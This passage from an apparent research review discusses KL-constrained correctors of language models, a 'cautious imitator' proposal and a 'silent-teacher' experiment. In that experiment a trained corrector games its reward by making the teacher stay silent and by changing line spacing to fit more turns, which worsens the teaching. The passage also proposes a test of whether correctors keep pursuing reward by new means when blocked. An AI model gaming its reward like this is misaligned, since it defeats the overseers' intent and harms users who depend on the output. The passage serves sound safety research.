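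The proposed alternative, "don't do anything I mightn't do", therefore keeps the KL limit but changes the reference to the cautious imitator, which asks for help when plausible models of the people disagree. The imitator would be of little use if it kept asking, but an earlier theorem shows that its requests become rare. The cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. Each step with at least a 10 percent chance of asking adds at least 0.001 to that sum, so there can be only finitely many such steps.

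Agreement among several trained networks might approximate the cautious imitator, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the networks might miss the same possibility. The method would also rule out good strategies that no person would use. They expect it to allow performance somewhat above the human level, but not the best possible.

### The closest experiment so far

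The silent-teacher experiment tests part of this argument with a real corrector under an enforced limit. One extra output of the trained layer sets the share of the remaining KL budget to use on the next token. The layer also receives the fraction of the conversation that remains, and its training counts late rewards as much as early ones. Training therefore favors planning the use of the budget across the conversation, and the layer has the information to do so.

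Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual method, a fixed KL penalty at each token. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the policy learned nothing, so they built the hard budget instead.

The trained corrector's behaviour fits the definition of an agenda fairly well. The nats it used early meant that silence required few nats for the rest of the conversation, and the quality of the teaching suffered. With 20 nats, it also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more turns into the 256 tokens and so earned more rewards. Bounding each reward between 0 and 1 did not prevent the problem.

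The 10-nat limit weakened the strategy by preventing the policy from changing the spacing. But the policy still used nearly all its KL budget trying to establish the silence. Even this budget lets an answer become about 22,000 times as likely on average, as measured by KL. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing when a student speaks. If they are right, the policy was further from human behaviour than its budget suggests.

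The results come from three training runs with 20 nats and four with 10. The researchers discarded one of the four because it learned to get much less reward than the others. They point out that the experiment does not confirm the whole theory. It shows that a corrector can redirect a language model into a simple, inhuman pattern that earns reward, but not that the best strategies for an advanced agent would be equally simple.

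No experiment described so far has directly tested whether a bounded corrector has a goal that it pursues by different means when circumstances change. Cohen and colleagues did not block the silence to see whether their corrector would switch to another way of earning reward. The studies of residual policies, logit correctors, steering and guards measured success, accuracy or harm, and did not look for this behaviour.

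A direct test would keep the base model, corrector and flawed reward the same, and vary only the limit and how far ahead training counts rewards. After training, the researchers would block the corrector's most used strategy, for example by replacing empty turns with ordinary ones, and check whether it still gained reward while lowering quality. If a corrector trained on long-term reward found another strategy and one trained on one-step scores did not, that would be good evidence that training on long-term reward had produced more than a habit. If neither did, researchers could conclude little about stronger base models, which give a corrector more strategies to use.
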